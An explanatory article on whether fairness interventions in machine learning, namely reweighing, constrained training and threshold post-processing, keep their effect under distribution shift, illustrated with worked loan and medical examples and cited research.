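# Do fairness interventions in machine learning survive distribution shift? What has been tested and what remains unknown

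## What do fairness interventions do, and what is a distribution shift?

A fairness intervention changes a machine learning model's training data, training objective or outputs to reduce a measured gap between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age. A distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the training data (the source) and the population on which the model is later used (the target).

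Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. In the lender's home state, the model approves one group twice as often as another, so the lender adjusts it until both groups get loans at the same rate. The lender then expands into a second state and uses the adjusted model there. Applicants in that state may earn less, carry different debts or repay at different rates, and the lender had no data on them when it made the adjustment, so the model may not approve the two groups at equal rates there.

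### Measuring a gap between groups

The table below gives invented counts for the home state, as if the lender knew whether each applicant would repay, including those it refused. The untreated model is the one the lender trained without a fairness intervention.

| Group and true outcome | Applicants | Approved by the untreated model | Approved by the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 60 | 54 | 45 |
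| Group 1, would default | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Group 2, would repay | 40 | 26 | 32 |
| Group 2, would default | 60 | 6 | 18 |

Let Y be the true outcome (1 for repayment), Ŷ the model's decision (1 for approval) and A the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=2)

The untreated model approves 64 of 100 people in group 1 and 32 of 100 in group 2, a demographic parity gap of 32 percentage points. The adjusted model approves 50 of 100 in each group, so its gap is zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and a model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it if the groups repaid at different rates.

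Their own two metrics compare people who have the same true outcome. Equal opportunity holds when the groups have equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=2, Y=1)

For the untreated model the rates are 54/60 and 26/40, or 90% and 65%. For the adjusted model they are 75% and 80%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 5. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates (the rates for Y=0), which here are the shares of future defaulters who get a loan. These are 25% and 10% for the untreated model, and 12.5% and 30% for the adjusted one. Researchers usually report the larger of the two differences as the equalized odds gap. By that measure the adjustment helped only a little, reducing the gap from 25 points to 17.5.

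Calibration within groups applies to scores. As Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define it, a score S is calibrated within groups if, among the members of any group who have score s, a share s turn out to have the positive outcome:

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s

Each model in the table can be treated as a score with two values, the repayment rate among the people it approves and the rate among those it refuses. The untreated model is then close to calibrated. Of the people it approves, 83% repay (84% in group 1 and 81% in group 2). Of those it refuses, 17% of group 1 and 21% of group 2 would have repaid. The adjusted model is far from calibrated. Of the people it approves, 77% repay, but the rate is 90% in group 1 and only 64% in group 2.

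Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, or the minimum over groups of P(Ŷ=Y | A=a). The untreated model is right for 84% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, and the adjusted model is right for 80% and 74%, so worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Unlike a gap between groups, worst-group accuracy cannot improve merely because the better-served group does worse. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train for it by minimising the loss of the group with the highest loss. The plain version of this method fails with large neural networks because they fit every training example in every group. With stronger regularisation (penalties or early stopping that limit such memorising), the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

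The adjustment improved three of these five measures and worsened two, and part of the reason is arithmetic. The share of a group with the positive outcome is its base rate, 60% and 40% in the table. Base rates often differ in real data too: in the Florida court records behind Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova derives the identity

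FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR,

where p is the base rate, FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that prove right, so two groups with the same PPV and TPR but different base rates must have different false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a matching result for scores: one that is calibrated within groups can also give both groups' future repayers the same average score, and likewise both groups' future defaulters, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

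### Three families of intervention

Surveys such as *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sort interventions into those that act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the outputs afterwards.

Reweighting acts on the data. In the standard version, which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call reweighing, each training example with sensitive attribute a and outcome y gets the weight

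w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the expected share of such people if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is their actual share in the data. In the loan data, the expected share is 25% for each of the four combinations. Group 1's repayers make up 30% of applicants, so each gets a weight of 0.83, while its defaulters make up 20% and each get 1.25. In group 2, repayers get 1.25 and defaulters get 0.83. After weighting, each group counts as 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, and the lender trains an ordinary model on the weighted data. In a small sample, a few people can receive much larger weights than others. In Kamiran and Calders's example with ten job applicants, the one rejected man has a weight of 2 and each of the three rejected women has 0.67. The procedure does not force the model's predictions to be balanced. Kamiran and Calders reason only that a model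 trained on data without the association between group and outcome will probably reproduce less of it.

Constrained training puts the fairness requirement into the training objective. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the lowest error among those whose fairness gap stays within a chosen tolerance. They assign a penalty to each fairness constraint and treat training as a game between two players. The first player picks the classifier that minimises error plus the penalties for any violations. The second raises the penalties on the constraints that this classifier violates. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The method is practical because each penalty adds to or subtracts from the loss for giving a positive prediction to a member of a particular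 group. The first player's task is therefore an ordinary weighted classification problem, which any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can solve.

For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the adjustment is a single number, δ, which is added to the penalty for approving anyone in group 1 and subtracted from the penalty for approving anyone in group 2. Each person's weight is the difference between the penalties for approving and refusing them. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and δ has reached 0.2. In group 1, approving a defaulter has a penalty of 1.2 and refusing them has none, so defaulters get a weight of 1.2. Approving a repayer has a penalty of 0.2 and refusing them has a penalty of 1, so repayers get a weight of 0.8. In group 2, repayers get 1.2 and defaulters get 0.8. These weights have the same ratio as the 1.25 and 0.83 from reweighing. But reweighing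 computes its weights once, from the labels, while the reductions method measures each new classifier's approval rates and keeps changing δ until the gap between the groups is within the tolerance.

The output is a randomised classifier, which makes each prediction using a classifier drawn at random from those trained in the successive rounds. If there are few constraints, a search over a grid of penalty weights can produce a single fixed classifier instead, but this classifier is somewhat less accurate or leaves a larger gap.

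Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues take the model's score and choose a separate decision threshold for each group. Moving a group's threshold produces different pairs of false positive rate and true positive rate, which form a curve. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate, which one fixed threshold per group can achieve. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, but the two groups' curves may meet only at the useless extremes of approving everyone or no one. A lender can still match the rates by randomising some decisions. For a given group, it can approve everyone above an upper threshold, refuse everyone below a lower one, and approve people in between with a set probability, which reaches points below the group's curve.

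The adjusted model in the table gives group 1 a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5%, against 80% and 30% for group 2. If the lender then approves a random one in five of the group 1 applicants it had refused, it accepts 3 more repayers and 7 more defaulters. Group 1's rates become 48/60 and 12/40, or 80% and 30%, so equalized odds holds. But group 1's accuracy drops from 80% to 76%, and its approval rate rises to 60% against 50% for group 2, so demographic parity no longer holds. Hardt and colleagues also found a loss from equalized odds in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. A lender choosing thresholds under equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify every group as poorly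 as the one whose repayment the score predicts worst.

Agarwal and colleagues compared all three methods on four datasets. Reweighing often left substantial gaps. Post-processing reduced the gaps until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions method, which generally matched or beat the alternatives. Post-processing also needs each person's sensitive attribute when a decision is made, while the other two methods need it only during training. These results are in-distribution because the researchers split each dataset at random, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. Their mathematical guarantee also covers only the distribution that produced the training data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues in which the performance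 of interventions depended even on how the data were randomly split into training and test sets.

All three methods take their settings from the source data. The weights come from its counts, the penalties from its gaps between groups, and the thresholds from its error rates.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for the input features, such as income and credit history, or the pixels of a medical image.

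- Demographic shift is a change in the proportions of the groups, P(A). A hospital trains a model mostly on young patients and then uses it in a town of pensioners. Researchers can also imitate this shift with data they already have: *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights existing data to match a new group proportion and leaves the model as it was.
- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features, P(X), while the link from features to outcome, P(Y | X, A), stays fixed. Applicants in the second state have lower incomes, but an applicant with a given income and credit history is as likely to repay as before.
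- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, overall or within a group, while P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. A disease is more common in one region than in another, and patients who have it show the same symptoms in both.
- Conditional shift is a change in P(Y | X, A) itself. After interest rates rise, applicants with identical files default more often. Many authors call this concept shift, and Barrainkua and colleagues give the medical example of patients whose illness progresses differently because of the medication they receive.
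- Compound shift is several of these at once. A new imaging device can produce different-looking pictures and also, by being easier to get in some places, bring in patients of different ages and different states of health.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* is the source of the device example, also tested which shifts were present in a real case. Their source data came from a service in two American states that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, and their target data came from similar cases in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44, compared with 40). Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one country than in the other. Even for the same condition in similar patients, the image data differed in ways such as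 the number of photographs per case. The shift was therefore compound, as Barrainkua and colleagues hold that most real shifts are.

Papers use "covariate shift" and "label shift" in narrower and wider senses. The definitions above are the narrow ones, in which one distribution changes and another specified one stays fixed. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, counts any change in P(X) as covariate shift and any change in P(Y) as label shift. Under these wider definitions one event can easily be both, since a state where more people repay will usually also have a different mix of incomes. Schrouff and colleagues use a third scheme, based on a causal diagram. They use "covariate shift" for a change in the distribution of the features given their causes, and "exclusive covariate shift" for a change in P(X) alone. In their skin example, the disease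 causes the image's appearance, so covariate shift is a change in P(X | Y, A), which the narrow definition of label shift holds fixed. A method described as robust to covariate shift may therefore offer no protection against what another paper calls covariate shift.

### Still fair, or still fairer?

Suppose the lender uses both of its models in two new states. Group 1 is the same there as at home. In group 2, a larger share of applicants would repay, but repayers and defaulters each have the same mix of characteristics as at home, so each model still approves the same fraction of repayers and the same fraction of defaulters as before. This is label shift within one group, and the approval rates can be calculated from the first table.

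| | Home state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 2 who would repay | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Demographic parity gap, untreated model | 32 points | 21 points | 10 points |
| Demographic parity gap, adjusted model | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Untreated gap minus adjusted gap | 32 points | 11 points | −10 points |

The adjusted model is no longer fair in either new state, where the gap now favours group 2. A model that is no longer fair on the target can still be fairer there than the untreated model would have been. This is true in the second state, where the intervention leaves the gap 11 points smaller than it would otherwise have been, but in the third state the intervention makes the gap larger.

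Studies often merge these questions, which can make an intervention look worse or better than it is. A researcher who follows only the adjusted model sees its gap grow from 0 to 10 points in the second state and may conclude that the intervention failed, although it still removes about half of the untreated model's gap there. Conversely, a small gap on the target is weak evidence for an intervention if the untreated model also has a small gap there. The skin study by Schrouff and colleagues addresses only the first question, whether a fair model stays fair after a shift. Their model was an ordinary image classifier whose accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points in the United States and by 12.86 in Colombia. This is strong evidence that a model can be fair in one country and unfair in another, but the study had no treated model for comparison, so it cannot show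 whether an intervention would have helped.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies a single post-processing method in eight evaluations, with data on courts, medical spending, education and two kinds of loan. Those datasets record different features and outcomes, so a researcher has to fit the method again for each domain. To learn whether an intervention survives a distribution shift, the researcher instead has to fit it once, on the source, and then compare the treated and untreated models on the same target. The effect on the target is the untreated model's gap there minus the treated model's gap.

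## Why can an intervention lose its effect on a new population?

Whichever kind of fairness intervention was used, a trained model is a fixed rule that turns a person's inputs into a decision. A fairness gap depends on both the rule and the people it is applied to. A gap that the lender closed in its home state can therefore reappear in the next state because the people are different, even though the model has not changed.

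### When a fairness gap carries over

Let V be the inputs that the model uses, and let E be the environment, a variable that marks whether a person belongs to the source or the target. Schrouff and colleagues set out when a gap is the same in both environments, drawing on the work of Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*:

- The demographic parity gap carries over if V is independent of E given A. Within each group, people's inputs have the same distribution on the source and on the target.
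- The equalized odds gap carries over if V is independent of E given A and Y. Among people of the same group who have the same true outcome, the inputs have the same distribution on the source and on the target.

For equal opportunity, Singh and colleagues require the second condition only among people with the positive outcome. The reason for all of these conditions is visible in the formula for a group's approval rate:

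P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, E=e) = Σ f(v) × P(V=v | A=a, E=e)

The sum runs over all possible inputs v, and f(v) is the model's probability of approving someone with those inputs. Since f is fixed, the approval rate can change only if the second factor does. Adding Y=1 or Y=0 to the conditions on both sides gives the same argument for true and false positive rates.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A gap can also stay the same because the inputs changed in ways that don't affect the model's predictions, or because both groups' rates moved by the same amount. The conditions don't depend on how a model was trained, so they apply to models with and without the intervention. When one of them holds for all the inputs, both models keep their gaps, so the intervention has the same effect on the target population as on the source. When none does, either gap can change, and the effect can shrink,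 grow or reverse.

The separate condition for accuracy is that Y is independent of E given V, meaning that people with the same inputs have the same chance of the positive outcome in both places. A model can meet this condition and fail the other two, so evidence that it predicts equally well in both places for people with the same inputs is not evidence that its fairness has transferred.

A causal graph helps identify which condition fails. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and it includes the environment as a variable, E. A variable's distribution, given its direct causes, can differ between source and target only if an arrow runs from E to that variable. One checks a condition by tracing every path from E to the inputs and asking whether holding the group fixed, or both the group and the outcome, blocks it.

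One example is a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. A patient's age affects both the disease and how the skin looks, and the disease affects the photograph. If the target population differs only in its mix of ages, the single arrow from E points to age. Every path from E to the photograph then runs through age, so holding age fixed blocks them all, and both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap carry over. If instead the disease is more common at a given age, the arrow from E points to the disease. Holding age fixed does not block the path from E through the disease to the photograph, so the demographic parity gap can change. Holding the disease fixed as well blocks that path, so the equalized odds gap carries over. If the target clinic uses a different camera, the arrow runs straight from E to the photograph, and no variable can be held fixed to block it.

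In lending, causation runs the other way, since income and debts affect repayment. Suppose interest rates rise and applicants default more often than earlier applicants with the same files, but the mix of files in each group stays the same. The model then approves the same share of each group as before, so the demographic parity gap doesn't change. The equalized odds gap may change, because different people now repay. Those who repay at the higher interest rate are likely to have stronger files than those who repaid at the lower one, and this difference may be larger in one group than in the other.

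The table applies the two conditions to each kind of shift, using simple graphs like those of Schrouff and colleagues.

| What changes | Example | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions (demographic shift) | Older patients | Carries over | Carries over |
| How common the outcome is within a group (label shift) | More cases of a disease | Can change | Carries over |
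| The link from features to outcome (conditional shift), with each group's features unchanged | Higher interest rates | Carries over | Can change |
| The features within a group (covariate shift) | Lower incomes | Can change | Can change |
| How the outcome shows in the features | A new camera | Can change | Can change |

A shift that combines several shifts violates every condition that any one of them violates. Schrouff and colleagues found arrows from E to age, disease and image in their skin data. They conclude that making a model fair on the source population guarantees fairness on the target population mostly when the shift is demographic.

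A graph can also show which input breaks a fairness condition. In an example by Singh and colleagues, a model predicts flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Age and exposure are causes of flu, while temperature is a symptom that also depends on age. The testing sites differ in their mix of ages and in whether they rely on patients or clinicians for temperature readings. Using temperature breaks the equalized odds condition, but a model that uses only age and exposure satisfies it. If the sites differed in exposure itself, dropping that input would not solve the problem. Keeping exposure would break the fairness conditions, and dropping it would break the condition for accuracy, because people of the same age would then have different chances of flu at different sites.

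Checking the conditions on real data is harder. Checking the demographic parity condition requires only inputs and group membership from the target population, but checking the equalized odds condition also requires outcomes, which a lender does not have until the new loans fall due. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that users must rely on background knowledge about which shifts are plausible, and advise making an independence assumption only where that knowledge supports it well.

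### Two worked examples

In the first example, a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group has the positive outcome. A group's selection rate is

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1−p),

where p is the base rate. Both groups have a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds at once. On the target, the base rate of one group falls to 0.3, while its positives and its negatives each look the same as before. Its selection rate becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 0.12, and the equalized odds gap is still zero.

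Other measures also give conflicting results. The model is still right for 80% of each group, so worst-group accuracy is unchanged. But only 63% of the people it selects in the changed group now have the positive outcome (0.24 out of 0.38), compared with 80% before. Two auditors using different metrics could therefore reach opposite verdicts about the model on the target population, and each would be correct for the metric they chose.

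*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies this kind of shift, in which base rates change within groups. It assumes that the user has full records from the source but at most inputs and group membership from the target, because outcomes there are expensive or slow to obtain. This user could see the 0.12 gap in selection rates appear, because measuring it doesn't require outcomes, but could not confirm that the error rates had stayed the same.

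In the second example, equalized odds fails even though the base rates don't change. One group's positive cases are a mix of easy ones, which the model detects with probability 0.9, and hard ones, which it detects with probability 0.5. On the source, 75% are easy, so the true positive rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. On the target, only 25% are easy, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the other group's rate is still 0.8, the two rates now differ by 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, the first group's selection rate also drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

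Each patient has the same chance of detection as a similar patient in the source population, but the mix of patients has changed. Equalized odds fails because the group's positive cases now have a different distribution of inputs, which group and outcome alone don't capture. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes how this can happen in medicine when different ultrasound referral policies lead to patients in one place being scanned at a later stage of disease than patients in another. Late-stage disease is usually easier to see, so a model could have equal true positive rates in one region and unequal ones in the next merely because one group waits longer for a referral there.

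### How each kind of intervention fails

Reweighting uses the wrong weights when the counts they were calculated from change. Suppose the source population has two groups of 500 people, with 300 positives in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Overall, 40% are positive, so the expected counts in each group are 200 positives and 300 negatives. Each weight is the expected count divided by the actual count.

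| | Source count | Weight | Weighted source count | Target count | Weighted target count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive | 300 | 0.67 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Group 1, negative | 200 | 1.50 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Group 2, positive | 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Group 2, negative | 400 | 0.75 | 300 | 300 | 225 |

In the source population, the weighted share of positives is 0.40 in both groups. In the target population, group 2 has 200 positives, and the old weights give shares of 0.40 for group 1 and 0.64 (400/625) for group 2. The old weights overcorrect because they count each of group 2's positives twice, when a weight of 1.25 would now be enough.

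The weights are used only in training, so the damage on the target appears in the model's decisions. If the model learned to select both groups at the same rate on the source, and people with a given outcome look the same on the target as on the source, the model selects group 2 at a higher rate there, as the lender's adjusted model did in the second state.

According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), Kamiran and Calders expect a model trained on balanced data to make balanced predictions in deployment. This assumes that the people in deployment resemble those in the training data.

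Constrained training limits the gap between groups only on the source sample, and nothing in the procedure favors a model that would also stay within the limit elsewhere. If a larger gap would allow higher accuracy, the algorithm will produce a model whose gap is right at the limit, so even a small shift that widens the gap will take the model over it.

A constraint on a group's average approval rate also allows the rates to differ within the group. Suppose a constrained model approves 50% of each group on the source, where young and old applicants are equally common. In group 1 it approves half of the young applicants and half of the old ones, while in group 2 it approves 70% of the young and 30% of the old. On a target where only a quarter of group 2 is young, the model approves 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% of that group. Group 1 stays at 50%, so the gap is now 10 points, although the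 model treats every applicant exactly as it would have on the source. A constraint for each age within each group would have prevented this particular failure, but only a user who knew that age would shift would have thought to add it.

Post-processing sets its thresholds using each group's distribution of scores on the source. Suppose that on the source, group 1's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and group 2's between 0 and 0.8. A single threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 2. To satisfy demographic parity, the user lowers group 2's threshold to 0.4, which selects 50% of each group. On the target, both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lower threshold now selects 60% of group 2, while the single threshold would have selected 50% of each group. The intervention therefore narrows the gap in selection rates by 12.5 percentage points on the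 source but widens it by 10 points on the target.

In this example, the untreated model became fair on the new population, and the intervention created the only gap. The numbers are invented, but a real case suggests the danger is real. Schrouff and colleagues used post-processing to bring an intensive-care model's gaps almost to zero, but in other units its equalized odds gap was larger than it had been without post-processing.

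Thresholds fitted for equalized odds are less vulnerable to some shifts than thresholds fitted for demographic parity. They depend on the scores of positives and negatives separately, so a change in base rates alone, as in the first worked example, does not change their error rates, but a change in the mix of easy and hard cases does. The same is true of constrained training, which suggests that the choice of metric may matter as much as the choice of method when the user has some idea of what shift to expect.

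### How large can the gap become?

The independence conditions show only whether a gap is safe. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive an upper limit on how large the gap can get when the target differs from the source by no more than a given amount. They measure the shift within each group and calculate the limit for the worst target within that amount. Their approach does not require a theory of why the population changes, which is useful when the model itself helps cause the change, as when borrowers rearrange their finances to meet a lender's threshold.

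Under label shift, they measure the shift in a group by the change in its base rate. If the base rate of group g changes by at most B_g, then for two groups

gap on target ≤ gap on source + Σ B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g|,

where the sum runs over the groups. In the first worked example, B is 0.2 for one group and 0 for the other, and TPR − FPR is 0.6. The limit is 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly the gap that appeared. The limit is less sharp when both groups move in the same direction. If both base rates fell by 0.2, it would be 0.24, but both selection rates would drop to 0.38 and the actual gap would be zero.

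The formula also shows that changes in base rates affect the demographic parity gap more when a model is accurate. A model that decides at random has equal true and false positive rates, so changes in base rates don't affect its gap. A perfect model selects exactly the people with the positive outcome, so its selection rates equal the base rates and change with them. Chen and colleagues call this a direct trade-off between accuracy and guarantees of fairness transfer. The trade-off applies only to demographic parity, since equalized odds does not change under label shift.

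Under covariate shift the measure of change is a ratio, ω, which states how common people with certain features are in a group on the target relative to the source. If nothing has changed, ω is 1 for everyone and its variance is zero. The limit for two groups is

gap on target ≤ gap on source + Σ √( β_g (1−β_g) × Var(ω_g) ),

where β_g is the group's selection rate on the source. The reasoning behind it is short. The change in a group's selection rate equals the covariance, on the source, between ω and the model's decision, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a decision that is either yes or no, the standard deviation is √(β(1−β)). This is greatest at a selection rate of 0.5, so a model that selects half of a group is potentially the most sensitive to shift.

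The example of the young and old applicants shows how loose the limit can be. In group 2, ω is 0.5 for the young and 1.5 for the old, its variance is 0.25, and the selection rate is 0.5. The limit is therefore √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25, while the gap grew only to 0.10. The limit is larger because it covers every model with that selection rate, including the worst one. A model that approved every old applicant and no young one would have gone from selecting 50% of the group to selecting 75%, a change equal to the limit.

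Equal opportunity under covariate shift has no formula as simple as these. Chen and colleagues find the highest and lowest true positive rates each group could have after the permitted shift, then take the combination with the largest gap between groups.

All of these limits assume that the user knows in advance how large the shift can be and that the shift is of the stated kind. According to the paper, users can't get the limit for a compound shift by adding up the limits for its parts unless they also know the distributions in between.

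They checked the formulas against 1,599,229 American census records from all fifty states, covering 2014 to 2018. The models used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were women and men. A statistical test first indicated which assumption fit the data better. Between states, features such as race and hours worked were much more likely to have shifted than income, so the researchers applied the covariate shift limits. Within a state over time, income was much more likely to have shifted than the features, so they applied the label shift limit. They then moved models with many pairs of thresholds from one state to another, or from 2014 to 2018.

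For shifts over time, the label shift limit for demographic parity was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the covariate shift limit for demographic parity was useful for only some thresholds. The covariate shift limit for equal opportunity was above the real gaps and was tighter for more accurate models. These results are encouraging given that neither assumption held exactly. But the limits describe how far a single model's gap can move, so they do not give the effect of an intervention on the target population.

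*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) also looks for worst cases and measures shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

### When the source is the biased population

A shift can also help an intervention, if the source is a distorted sample and the target is closer to what the user wanted to model. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study this possibility. They judge an intervention by the model's accuracy on the target, and they assume that a model's error rate within each group is the same on the source and the target, so that only the sizes of the groups differ.

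Their first result concerns models that must have equal error rates in both groups. Suppose an untreated model has an error rate of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and the best model with equal rates has 18% in each. On a source where the majority makes up 90% of people, the untreated model errs 12% of the time and the fair one 18%, so fairness seems costly. On a target with groups of equal size, the untreated model errs 20% of the time and the fair one still 18%. The theorem gives the share of the majority at which the two are level:

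(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 0.6

Enforcing fairness improves accuracy on the target population if the majority group makes up less than 60% of it, and reduces accuracy if the majority makes up more. Mild distortion in the source data is therefore not enough for the intervention to improve accuracy on the target.

The second result gives conditions under which enforcing fairness recovers the best possible model for the target. For a constraint like equalized odds, it is enough that the best model for the target is itself fair, and that the source and target have the same error rates within each combination of group and outcome and the same overall share of positives. The proportions of the groups within each outcome can then differ by any amount, because a fair model has the same error rate in every group for a given outcome, so its total error does not depend on those proportions. A fair model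 therefore has the same error on the source and the target, and the best fair model for the source is also the best fair model for the target.

Enforcing fairness on the source can lower accuracy on the target even when the best model for the target is fair. Maity and colleagues construct a case where this happens because the source is distorted in a direction that the constraint does not correct. They also relate their work to a 2019 proof by Blum and Stangl that equal opportunity can recover the best model when a disadvantaged group's positive examples are missing from the training data or mislabeled.

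In simulations, one group became progressively rarer in the source while the target held both groups in equal numbers. Over 100 runs, the model trained under equalized odds kept almost the same accuracy on the target however rare the group became. The baseline was less accurate except when the source and target were identical, where the two models performed alike. When the minority cases with each outcome were rarest, at 1% of the whole sample, the baseline got one of the four combinations of group and outcome entirely wrong, and its accuracy was close to 75%.

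They also used the COMPAS records of American defendants, with four groups defined by gender and race, and built a target population by sampling equal numbers from each group. On this target, the constrained model was right for 65.2% of people and the baseline for 63.4%. On the unbalanced source data, the constrained model was right for 66.0% and the baseline for 66.8%. A test on source data alone would therefore have shown the intervention slightly reducing accuracy.

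The gain of 1.8 points is not large compared with the margins of about 1 point on each figure, and the researchers built the target to meet the main requirement of their theorem. The baseline model also had a loose fairness constraint rather than none. The experiment suggests that the mechanism works on real records when its conditions hold, but it does not show how often they hold.

Jones and Glocker study methods that remove information about the sensitive attribute from a model's internal representation of an image. They prove that, if training and test data have the same distribution, such a method cannot remove information that an ordinary model would have used without losing some information useful for prediction. Anyone who expects the method to do no harm is therefore assuming that the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used.

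They tested these methods on medical images, training on data with built-in biases and testing on data without them, across eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Where a patient's group was easy to tell from the image, as sex is from a chest X-ray, the methods raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group and maintained it for the other. Where the group was hard to tell, the methods substantially lowered accuracy for both. So an intervention may not help even when the shift removes the bias.

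A user cannot tell from the training data which situation they are in. If one group has few positives in the source data, records of its positives may be missing, in which case a fairness constraint can bring the model closer to the truth. Alternatively, the outcome may really be rarer in that group, in the target population as well as the source. Jones and Glocker observe that opposing causal explanations like these can fit the same dataset equally well.

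## How is an intervention tested under shift, and on which data?

Researchers use the term "robustness test" for two different experiments. In a refitting test, they fit the model and the intervention separately in each of many populations and measure the fairness gap on held-out people from the same population. In a source-to-target test, they fit the model and the intervention once, on the source population, and apply the result unchanged to the target, so only this test measures whether fairness transfers.

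In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on American census records. For the refitting test, they trained a separate model in each of the 50 states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, applied three interventions and measured the demographic parity gap in the same state. One intervention, which rewrites the features to reveal less about the sensitive attribute, reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. For the source-to-target test, they trained a model in one state, adjusted its thresholds there until the groups' selection rates matched, then used the same model and thresholds in the other 49.

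A refitting test cannot detect outdated weights or thresholds, because the researcher calculates new ones for every population. In the earlier post-processing example, the thresholds that closed the gap on the source produced a gap on the target. A researcher who refitted the method on the target would choose new thresholds and find no gap, so the method would pass on both. For a user with labelled data from each population, refitting does show whether a method works in many kinds of population. A lender entering a new state has no repayment records there, so it needs a source-to-target test.

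Training one model on data pooled from every state and testing it in each state does not test transfer either, because every test state contributed training data.

### Choices in a source-to-target test

The shift can be natural, resampled or synthetic. A natural shift is a real difference between two places or years. It is the most realistic kind, but several things usually change at once and the researcher does not know exactly what changed. For a resampled shift, the researcher draws a source and a target from one dataset in different proportions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, split Californians at the age of 25 and took 80% of the source and 20% of the target from the younger group. Because the sampling depended only on age, which was one of the model's inputs, the relationship between features and outcome stayed the same,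 making this a covariate shift. For a synthetic shift, the researcher generates or alters the records. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, generated artificial bank applications and chose how common fraud would be in each age group before and after a certain month. Resampled and synthetic shifts can show which change breaks an intervention, but an intervention that survives one of them may still fail when several things change at once.

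Researchers must also decide how much target data a method may use. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) allows none. A looser test provides the features and groups of people in the target population without their outcomes. This is enough to reset thresholds for demographic parity, but not for equalized odds. If a method may also use many target outcomes, researchers could refit everything, and the test would no longer measure transfer. They should therefore compare a method that needs target data with an ordinary intervention refitted on the same data.

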